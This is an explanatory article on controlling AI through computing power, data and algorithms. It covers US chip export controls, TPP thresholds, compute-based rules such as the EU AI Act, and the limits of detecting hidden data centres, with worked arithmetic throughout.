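# Controlling AI through computing power, data or algorithms

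## What goes into an AI system, and where can a state intervene?

Input controls on artificial intelligence are laws and government policies that limit or steer the resources developers need to build AI systems, mainly computing power, data and algorithms. A government can instead regulate how companies develop AI models or how people use them. The best-known input controls are the restrictions that the United States placed on sales of AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised several times since. Supporters see such controls as a way to slow a military rival or stop someone from building a dangerous system. Critics answer that they reduce domestic companies' sales and push the rival to make its own chips, and that better algorithms will make the controls less effective anyway.

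### The AI triad

In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which calls computing power, data and algorithms the "AI triad". Buchanan, who later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, summarised modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was an older kind of system that drew heavily on knowledge supplied by grandmasters. In machine learning, the developer instead supplies examples and a procedure for learning from them.

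Data are the examples a model learns from, which can be text, images, recordings, or people's ratings of a model's answers. The algorithm is the method a developer uses to build or run a model, including its architecture (how the parts of the network connect) and its training recipe. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, and it comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres.

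Buchanan's example was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, and trained a model with 175 billion learned parameters to predict the next word. Buchanan describes the product as an algorithm with learned parameters, but a regulator needs to distinguish between the two. People write the algorithm, while training produces the parameters, also called model weights. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without paying for a training run, which a rival with only the algorithm would still need.

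Skilled people are a fourth input, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat them as necessary to the other three. They point out that the inventors of the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, had about as much data and compute as earlier researchers but contributed a new idea. States have little control over such people. Privacy and the freedoms of thought and association limit what a democratic government may do to its researchers, and talent can't be counted the way chips can. Citation scores, for example, vary by field and favour older scientists. Under the Defense Production Act, a US president can require companies to supply products for national defence but cannot draft their researchers, as Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) note in *AI Policy Levers*, a review of the US government's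 legal tools.

A state's remaining options are mostly visa policy and research funding. Stricter visa vetting may keep technical knowledge from a rival, but it also deprives American companies and universities of staff, while admitting more people raises the risk that some of them will take secrets out of the country. Researchers can also restrict AI themselves. Google, for example, withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after its employees protested.

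### From the chip factory to the user

GPT-3 is small and old by 2026 standards, but newer models are still usually built and delivered the same way. OpenAI trained it on V100 chips, which the American company Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced. To make newer chips, TSMC also needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. A government can therefore restrict sales of finished chips, or of the machines, software and parts that a chip factory needs. In December 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added controls on chipmaking equipment and on the fast memory that AI chips use.

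The chips then go into a data centre. Microsoft supplied the one for GPT-3, and most AI developers likewise rent their compute from a large cloud company. Such sites are hard to overlook because of their size. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A state can decide who may buy or rent such a cluster, require the cloud company to check its customers' identities, or withhold the building permit and the power connection.

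In the data centre, compute, data and algorithm meet in the training run. Training builds a model from data. The computer has the model guess the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, compares the guess with the real text, and shifts the weights slightly so that the right token becomes likelier next time. It repeats this over the whole collection of text. The unit for counting the work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. For models like GPT-3 a common approximation is:

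training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

OpenAI reported training GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on about 300 billion tokens. The estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

This number is a total, though writers on the subject often confuse it with a speed. The European Union's AI Act counts all the operations used in training, however long they take, but *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the Act's threshold as 10^25 operations per second. Suppose a developer has 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^25 in about two weeks. Half as many chips would take four weeks. A limit on the total therefore constrains the model, while a limit on the speed of a chip or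 cluster only constrains how quickly its owner can finish.

Before or during a training run, a government can require notice of the run, require safety tests, or ban runs above a certain size. At this stage it can also act on the data through privacy or copyright law, and on the algorithms through secrecy rules.

The expensive product of training is a file containing the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3's file takes up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. OpenAI kept the file and sold access to the model over the internet. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and such models are called open-weight. A state can set security standards for the file, require a licence to export it, or forbid its publication. It has to act before the file spreads, because it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

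The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model each time a user types a question. It takes about two operations per weight per token, so a 1,000-token answer from GPT-3 takes some 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. Roughly 900 million such answers would use as much compute as the training run did. A popular service reaches that number quickly, which is why most AI compute goes to inference. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. But running one copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips. A regulator can easily find a big commercial service and impose duties on it, and the law can forbid particular uses to everyone, but a private user with a copied model file and a small rack of chips is harder to find.

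### Three points of intervention

The possible restrictions along this path fall under three headings, which differ in whom they bind.

A supply-side control restricts who may obtain an input to AI, such as chips, chipmaking equipment or data. In October 2022, for example, the US barred unlicensed sales of the most capable AI chips to China.

A development rule places a duty or limit on those who build a model before the model is released, or "upstream". The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to assess and reduce the serious risks their models pose.

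A use rule governs what people may do with a finished model ("downstream"). For example, the same Act forbids employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

Compute appears under two of these headings, which causes some confusion. The European threshold treats the amount of compute used in training as a rough sign of which models deserve attention. It does not restrict access to chips, and a developer who accepts the duties may train as large a model as it likes. An American chip restriction withholds the hardware from a buyer but imposes no duty on any model that the buyer still manages to train.

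### How an export licence works

The strongest supply-side controls on AI so far are export controls, which legally require exporters to obtain a government licence before sending goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses.

The exporter first checks whether American rules cover the item. Even if they do, it may not need a licence. According to BIS's *What is a reexport?*, a guide for companies outside the United States, that depends on the item's classification on a control list, the country of destination, and who will use the item and for what. If a licence is required and no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS. The outcome then depends heavily on the standard officials apply. They refuse applications under a "presumption of denial"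 unless the applicant can show strong reasons for approval, while "case-by-case review" means they weigh each sale.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips from the first standard to the second for sales to China and Macau. The exporter still needs a licence. It must state how many units have gone to customers in the United States and certify that American supply is sufficient, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains in *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China*. The conditions BIS announced with the rule also require the Chinese purchaser to have procedures for screening its own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the product.

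American export controls still apply to covered goods after they leave the United States. Shipping a covered item from one foreign country to another is a re-export, so a distributor in Malaysia that forwards a controlled chip to China must itself apply to BIS for a licence. If the goods merely pass through Malaysia on their way to China, the law treats the original shipment as an export to China. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the American rules, a company that shows controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rules exclude published information and ordinary academic research, so a licence requirement can cover a company's secret method but not a university's published paper describing a similar one.

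American law also covers many goods that no American company made, in some cases because of the American parts they contain. A product falls under US rules if American components that would themselves need a licence for the destination make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for countries that the United States designates as supporters of terrorism. A foreign server worth $100,000 with $30,000 of controlled American parts exceeds the limit for most destinations. BIS has removed the minimum share for certain chipmaking machines.

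The other route, the foreign direct product rule, can cover a chip with no American parts, because it depends on how the chip was made. An advanced AI chip from a plant in Taiwan comes under US rules if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if an essential piece of the plant's equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. Since 2022 BIS has written versions of this rule specifically for advanced computing, and the current one applies wherever the chip is going. Foreign companies have reason to obey because BIS can penalize offenders and cut them off from American exports, including the machines and software their factories depend on.

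### What the state wants from a control

Governments use these tools for several purposes, which official statements do not always separate. One is to deny a rival some capability. In December 2024, BIS wrote that new rules were meant "to impair the capability" of certain countries and companies to produce advanced chips. A second is to prevent anyone, including the state's own companies, from building a dangerous model. A third is to see what developers are building, because governments often learned of important models only when the companies announced them.

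A chip embargo may serve the first aim well but do nothing for the second, since domestic developers remain free to train whatever they like. It may even harm the third, because a foreign developer that switches from rented American chips to home-made ones no longer leaves records with an American cloud company. A duty to report serves the third aim but not the first two. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American companies to tell the government about very large training runs and to share their safety-test results. Officials could see the runs, but the reporting duty by itself did not stop any of them or deny China anything. A cap on training at home would address dangerous domestic models, but a government preoccupied with its rival would reject it because it restricts the country's own developers.

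Commercial aims also make these policies harder to judge. Fischer and colleagues list strengthening the domestic AI and chip industries among the motives for several American policy tools, and the H200 decision fits that description. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, defended the sales by arguing that they would strengthen American technology, provided that the conditions protected national security. Someone who wants China to have as little compute as possible will see each approved licence as a failure, while someone who wants Chinese developers to keep depending on Nvidia may see it as a success.

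Even completely successful denial would not settle whether AI is safe. Looking back in late 2025 on his time in government, Buchanan argued that a lead in compute gives the United States time rather than safety, according to the summary in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. Whether that time makes anyone safer depends on what the leading country's own developers do with it, and an export licence places no duty on them.

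## Why is computing power easier to control than data or algorithms?

The US government has placed its strongest controls on chips, though it could have tried to slow its rivals by guarding data, algorithms or researchers instead. Sastry and colleagues, who give the fullest defence of that choice, argue that computing power is central to advanced AI and that governments can monitor and withhold it in ways that don't work for the other inputs.

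Computing power, or compute, matters because of what researchers call scaling laws. In many areas of AI, a model's error on its training task falls smoothly, and so predictably, as developers add compute, data and weights. Developers have acted on this, and the training compute of notable models doubled roughly every six months after 2010. The compute that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so companies made up the difference by buying more chips and connecting them in larger clusters, which governments can look for. Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, which needs more compute than some other kinds of AI, biases their analysis towards compute.

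### The four properties

They name four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, meaning that outsiders can notice large amounts of it. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable, so officials can set a limit in numbers and check it. Finally, it comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies control several essential steps. The authors rate compute on each property alongside data, algorithms, skilled people and the finished model:

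| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgement. The paper gives no scoring method and mostly defends its ratings for compute, so readers have to infer the reasons for several of the other ratings. Some of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which trains very large models itself. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors call suspicion of a bias towards AI developers "healthy".

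Compute rates high on detectability because a large AI data centre can cover several football fields, cost billions of dollars and need a building permit and a power connection. Data and algorithms leave no such traces, and the text used to train GPT-3 would fit on a laptop. Lamberth and Scharre make a similar point about weapons in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*: a rival may be able to see an autonomous vehicle's sensors, but not the algorithm that interprets them. A trained model is also hard to detect because a copy can run on a few dozen chips almost anywhere. Talent presumably gets a medium rating because researchers publish and have known employers, although an outsider often can't tell what they are working on.

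Computing power is excludable because the holder of a chip can stop someone from using it by disconnecting it, and can expel a hacker after noticing the intrusion. Algorithms rate low on excludability because anyone who reads a published method can use it. The medium ratings cover mixed cases. A hospital can restrict access to its patient records, but nobody can restrict access to the public web. A state can refuse a researcher a visa, but cannot take back what the researcher already knows. The medium rating for trained models averages two very different situations, and a regulator will face one or the other. A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers, but has almost no control over them after someone steals or publishes them.

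Officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it communicates with other chips. They can also count the words in a dataset, but the count is a poor measure of how much a model will learn from them. To measure an algorithm, researchers have to run experiments that compare how much compute two methods need for the same result. Talent is even harder to measure, and officials cannot tell what a trained model can do by counting its weights.

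The last row of the table covers the number of suppliers. Almost everyone produces data. Leading companies employ many of the best researchers and keep some of their methods secret, but universities around the world also train people and publish algorithms, which fits the two medium ratings. Trained models rate high because only tens of organisations work at the frontier.

### Why nobody can recall a published paper

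Computing power is easier to control than data or algorithms in large part because chips are what economists call excludable and rival. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and rival if one party's use prevents another's at the same time. A parking space behind a barrier is both, while street lighting is neither, which makes it a public good. An H100 working on one company's training run cannot work on another's at the same time. A cloud company can rent the same chip to one customer after another, but only for a total of 24 hours a day.

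Suppose a company publishes a paper on a better training method, and a regulator orders it taken down an hour later. Everyone who downloaded the paper still has it and can easily pass it on, and a reader who understood the method can write it out again from memory. Few people could reproduce a dataset from memory, but it is just as easy to copy. Copyright, contracts and criminal law can deter some people from using the copies, but they are much weaker across borders. Sastry and colleagues worry that restrictions on information will mainly hold back domestic and law-abiding developers. They cite the US government's failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s as an example.

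Secret model weights are excludable but not rival. The developer can refuse access, but a thief can copy the file without removing the original and give copies to any number of other people.

### How large is a large training run?

A run of 10^26 FLOP shows how much hardware a developer has to gather. President Biden's 2023 executive order used this figure as its general reporting threshold. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. In practice a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so assume that it achieves 40 per cent of that speed:

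useful speed per chip = 0.4 × 10^15 = 4 × 10^14 operations per second

total chip time = 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

chips needed for 100 days = 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

At eight chips per server, that is about 3,600 servers. Each draws 10.2 kilowatts, for a total of 37 megawatts before cooling. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes a rule of thumb that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. At 700 watts per H100, that gives a similar total of about 41 megawatts.

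The results of the run take up far less room. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. That fits on a drive the size of a paperback, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit it in about four and a half hours. A paper describing the training method might be a few megabytes, which the same connection sends in a fraction of a second.

A developer with fewer chips can only partly compensate by training for longer. The same run takes about 290 days with 10,000 H100s and nearly eight years with 1,000, by which time the model would be long out of date. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that chip controls can work even if some chips leak through, because a prohibited developer needs a great many of them. Smuggling in 1,000 of the 29,000 chips provides only about 3 per cent of the cluster, whereas anyone who obtains a single copy of the weights has the entire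 model.

### Who makes and owns the chips

The supply chain starts with ASML and its monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some engineers think a factory could make high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently. Chip factories need many other specialised machines, and most come from a few countries. According to *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), companies based in the United States accounted for 47 per cent of chipmaking equipment, those in Japan for 30 per cent and those in the Netherlands for 17 per cent.

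TSMC uses such machines to make the logic chips that do the calculations. It has the vast majority of the world's capacity at the advanced 3- and 5-nanometre generations, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and it also essentially controls the advanced packaging that joins logic to memory. This high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor very quickly, comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

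Memory and packaging may be easier places to apply controls than logic factories. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that the four leading American designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took much of the rest, so a restriction at the logic stage has to separate AI chips from many ordinary ones. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, by contrast, go almost entirely into AI. All three memory makers are also effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, so a buyer who loses one supplier can't easily switch to another.

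Chip design is somewhat less concentrated than it was. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at more than 90 per cent, but that category excludes the chips Google designs for itself. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, which compares computing capacity across different kinds of chip, shows that Nvidia supplied 65.5 per cent of the capacity the leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google's share works out at about 22 per cent, AMD and Amazon had about 5 per cent each, and China's Huawei had 3 per cent.

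A handful of companies own most of the finished chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. All five are American, so US regulators can easily reach them, even though some of their data centres are abroad.

However, no single government controls the whole chain. The essential companies are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States, so an American restriction depends on the other governments cooperating or on their companies obeying American rules. The concentration could also fade. China and the United States are both subsidising new factories at home, and a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to learn to make them.

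### Flynn's order of priorities

Carrick Flynn, writing for CSET two and a half years before the United States restricted AI chip sales to China, ranked chipmaking equipment first among the possible targets for control. The machines are large, rare and expensive. At the time, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines made a few dozen a year, at about $116 million each. A buyer would struggle to smuggle or copy one, and without such equipment would have to keep buying chips from the United States and its allies.

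Flynn advised against broad controls on chips until strong controls on chipmaking equipment were in place. Until then, he preferred narrow restrictions on particular users and military purposes. He argued that if broad chip controls came first, China would use imported machines to make replacements. He cited the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. By his account, it was built with local processors after US controls blocked a sale by Intel. It was then the world's fastest supercomputer for two years.

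Flynn wanted no new controls on general-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms or most datasets. Companies such as Google give away general-purpose software because they profit when others use and improve it, so they have little reason to prevent copying, and researchers abroad already have it. Requiring licences would have burdened American start-ups and driven away foreign researchers without keeping much from China. He made an exception for specialised software, such as surveillance tools, and for militarily sensitive data. Sellers of specialised software want to prevent copying anyway, and he thought existing rules, with natural extensions, could cover both the software and the data.

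Later policy followed Flynn's recommendations on equipment and mostly on general-purpose software, but not on the order in which to impose controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted advanced chips and the machines for making them in the same package, so the equipment controls had no time to take effect before the chip controls began. China had also had years to buy the machines. The 2026 decision to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, with checks on the buyers, is closer to Flynn's proposal because the controls on chipmaking equipment remain.

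### Where the four properties weaken

Large clusters of AI chips are much easier to detect than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how an international agreement limiting AI might find hidden clusters. A data centre with about 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts, needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the air-cooled units found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from one researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.

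Those results also assume that owners aren't hiding their sites. If they are, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the cluster of 29,000. Sastry and colleagues mention underground data centres, though they knew of no AI supercomputer in one. The power supply might not reveal a site either. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could generate enough electricity off the grid. They also estimate that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued for five years, the 37-megawatt run would need about 3.5 megawatts.

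Sales records partly make up for this. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for more than thirty clusters of 29,000. A single owner is very unlikely to hold them all, but there is still a lot of room for error even in a well-documented market. Tracking new chips from the factory onwards would be easier than finding old ones, because so few factories make them.

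Consumer chips are harder to control because millions of people own graphics cards for games. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, and Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting them as far as possible to protect privacy and limit the burden on ordinary users. For now, the exemption does little to weaken control over the most advanced models. Thousands of chips training one large model must constantly exchange results, and home internet connections are far too slow for the usual methods. Researchers are working on methods that need less communication and would let a developer spread a training run over many small sites. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect such methods to make inspections for hidden clusters less useful, though whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip would still help.

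Some worrying models can be trained without a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. By the same arithmetic as before, 29 H100s, or four servers, could perform 10^23 FLOP in 100 days. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous biological model of that size would also catch many harmless projects. Changing a finished model can take even less computing power. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model, with one graphics processor and $200.

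A regulator with a complete count of chips would still not know what they are computing. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* notes, so a list of owners would miss two of the most important developers. Cloud companies can see how many chips a customer rents, of what type and for how long, and Heim and colleagues suggest that network traffic can help to distinguish training from inference. A cluster that answers users' questions constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas a training cluster usually reads from storage on the same site. But these signs do not show whether a model is learning to write advertisements or malware. Inspectors would need to see the customer's code and data to find out, which raises serious problems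 of privacy and commercial secrecy. The customer could also change the software after the inspectors leave, and Lamberth and Scharre observe that a software update takes much less time than building another missile.

A chip can perform more operations per second if each one uses less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many at 8 bits as at 16, so a legal limit on computing power has to specify the precision or adjust for it. Epoch AI compares different chips by their peak speed at 8 bits, but cautions that a chip's usefulness depends on the task.

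### Is compute like uranium?

Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, another physical input to a powerful technology. Both pass through a long and expensive process before they are useful. Countries concentrate uranium ore and then enrich it for power stations or bombs, while developers use chips to train models that may do good or harm. Inspectors can measure both the enrichment of uranium and the performance of a chip. Nuclear agreements rely on detailed accounts of who holds material and where it goes, backed by inspections, seals and remote monitoring. Governments could keep similar accounts for chips, from the factory to the data centre.

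Chips should be easier to control than nuclear-related goods in one respect. The dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking have only one. The nuclear record is also somewhat encouraging, since few countries have acquired nuclear weapons, although North Korea did so partly through illegal trading networks. But governments built the nuclear system piecemeal over decades, often after a crisis, so its record is little evidence of whether they could set up a similar one for chips in advance.

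The physical comparison between chips and uranium is loose. A chip is closer to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre is closer to an enrichment plant, because chips do not become part of the model and can be reused for another training run or to serve customers. Chips also give off no radiation, so border guards cannot find them with the detectors used for nuclear material. Enriched uranium has a fairly narrow range of uses, whereas the chips that could train a dangerous model are also used to recommend videos and help design drugs.

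Enriched uranium and compute also differ in how well the dangerous amount is known. The amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs depends mostly on physics, so inspectors can estimate a country's "breakout time", the shortest time it would need to produce enough for one weapon. One could make a similar estimate for a computing cluster. For example, 29,000 H100s would need 100 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. But nobody knows how much compute a dangerous capability requires, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount.

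The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most seriously once a model has been trained. A country with a weapon design still needs enriched material, and more of it for every additional bomb. Someone with a model's weights can make any number of copies without another training run, and needs relatively few chips to run one. Sastry and colleagues conclude that AI companies need strong security for their weights, and that governments should have controls in place before the weights of dangerous models become widely available.

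## How do controls on chips work in practice?

Export officials can't tell what a chip will be used to train, so the American rules classify chips by performance and then set limits based on the buyer and destination. BIS has revised these rules several times since October 2022, often to close loopholes that chip designers or their customers had found. The early revisions dealt with chips that Nvidia had slowed just enough to sell legally. The latest, published in November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries instead of buying them.

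### How the rules score a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same.

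TPP is a peak figure, so two chips with the same score can differ a good deal in practice. For example, the H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory.

### Chips made to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). A chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS now calls TPP and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processor but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar version of the H100.

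In October 2023 BIS dropped the limit on connection speed and added one on "performance density", as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The A800 now needed a licence because of its TPP alone. The density limit was meant to prevent a different workaround, replacing one large chip with several small ones that each have a TPP below 4,800. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 10, well above the main limit of 5.92, so it needs a licence despite its lower TPP.

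BIS also required exporters to notify it before selling some chips just below the new limits. It extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries, and it added chipmaking equipment to the list, apparently to match new Japanese and Dutch restrictions.

Nvidia then designed the H20. It scored 2,368, just under a lower limit of 2,400, but its memory was faster than the H100's. That made it poor for training but good for inference, which depends heavily on how quickly the chip can fetch a model's weights from memory. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025.

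Limits on finished chips did not stop Chinese companies from buying parts to make their own. In December 2024 BIS restricted one such part, high-bandwidth memory. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists eight new and eight revised entries on the control list, covering memory, chipmaking equipment and related software and technology. BIS also added two foreign direct product rules, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). Without such rules, a factory in South Korea or Japan could have supplied Chinese companies with items that American factories were barred from selling them.

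### The tiers that never took effect

By January 2025, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become some of the largest importers of American AI chips. The Biden administration responded that month with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies would have faced few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would still have faced a presumption of denial. The middle tier, which included India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, would have had quotas. BIS set the basic quota at 790 million TPP per country through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The rule would also have controlled exports of some models' weights.

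Industry and allied governments protested against the rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026. Some of the rule's ideas survived in individual agreements and licences. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that the administration still demanded many of the same customer checks, country by country or case by case.

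### The conditions for selling to China

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of chips that score below 21,000 and have a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores 20,919, just under the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 does not qualify because it scores about 36,000.

The exporter must show that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 300,000 of a given chip, Chinese customers can receive 150,000. For comparison, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 H100s, roughly a fifth of that number. The cap keeps Chinese purchases of a chip below American ones, but it doesn't set an absolute limit on China's computing power. It applies to each product separately,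 so a second eligible chip comes with its own allowance.

The exporter must also state in its certificate about American supply that the Chinese orders will not take up factory capacity needed for American customers. The independent laboratory may test a sample of each shipment instead of every chip. The buyer's checks on its customers must prevent unauthorised remote access, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

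BIS kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies outside China. A company in Shanghai might therefore get a licence to install H200s in China, but probably not in its own data centre in Malaysia. It could still rent H200s in someone else's Malaysian data centre.

### Renting chips in another country

An older BIS interpretation had made such rentals look legal. BIS had advised that a cloud company providing computing power was not exporting anything, because it sent the customer no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 BIS restricted exports of chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going, but did not say whether the restriction covered renting chips to such a company.

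BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from restricted countries. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. They include a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

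Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. For H100s, the limit works out as:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for several other chips:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
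| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The limit is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer order without a licence. The 758 H100s fit into 95 servers, which draw about one megawatt before cooling, a tenth of the size at which researchers could reliably identify data centres in satellite images. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is roughly eight times the compute used for GPT-3, but a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years. Chinese developers can still rent enough computing power for research and smaller models without a licence, but not enough at one site for the largest training runs.

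Splitting the work between two buildings does not avoid the limit if they are "linked data centres", which share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The Chinese law firm AnJie Broad points out in *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) that the text does not settle whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all restricted customers together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same centre, each uses about 1.6 million TPP, but together they use 15.8 million and exceed the limit.

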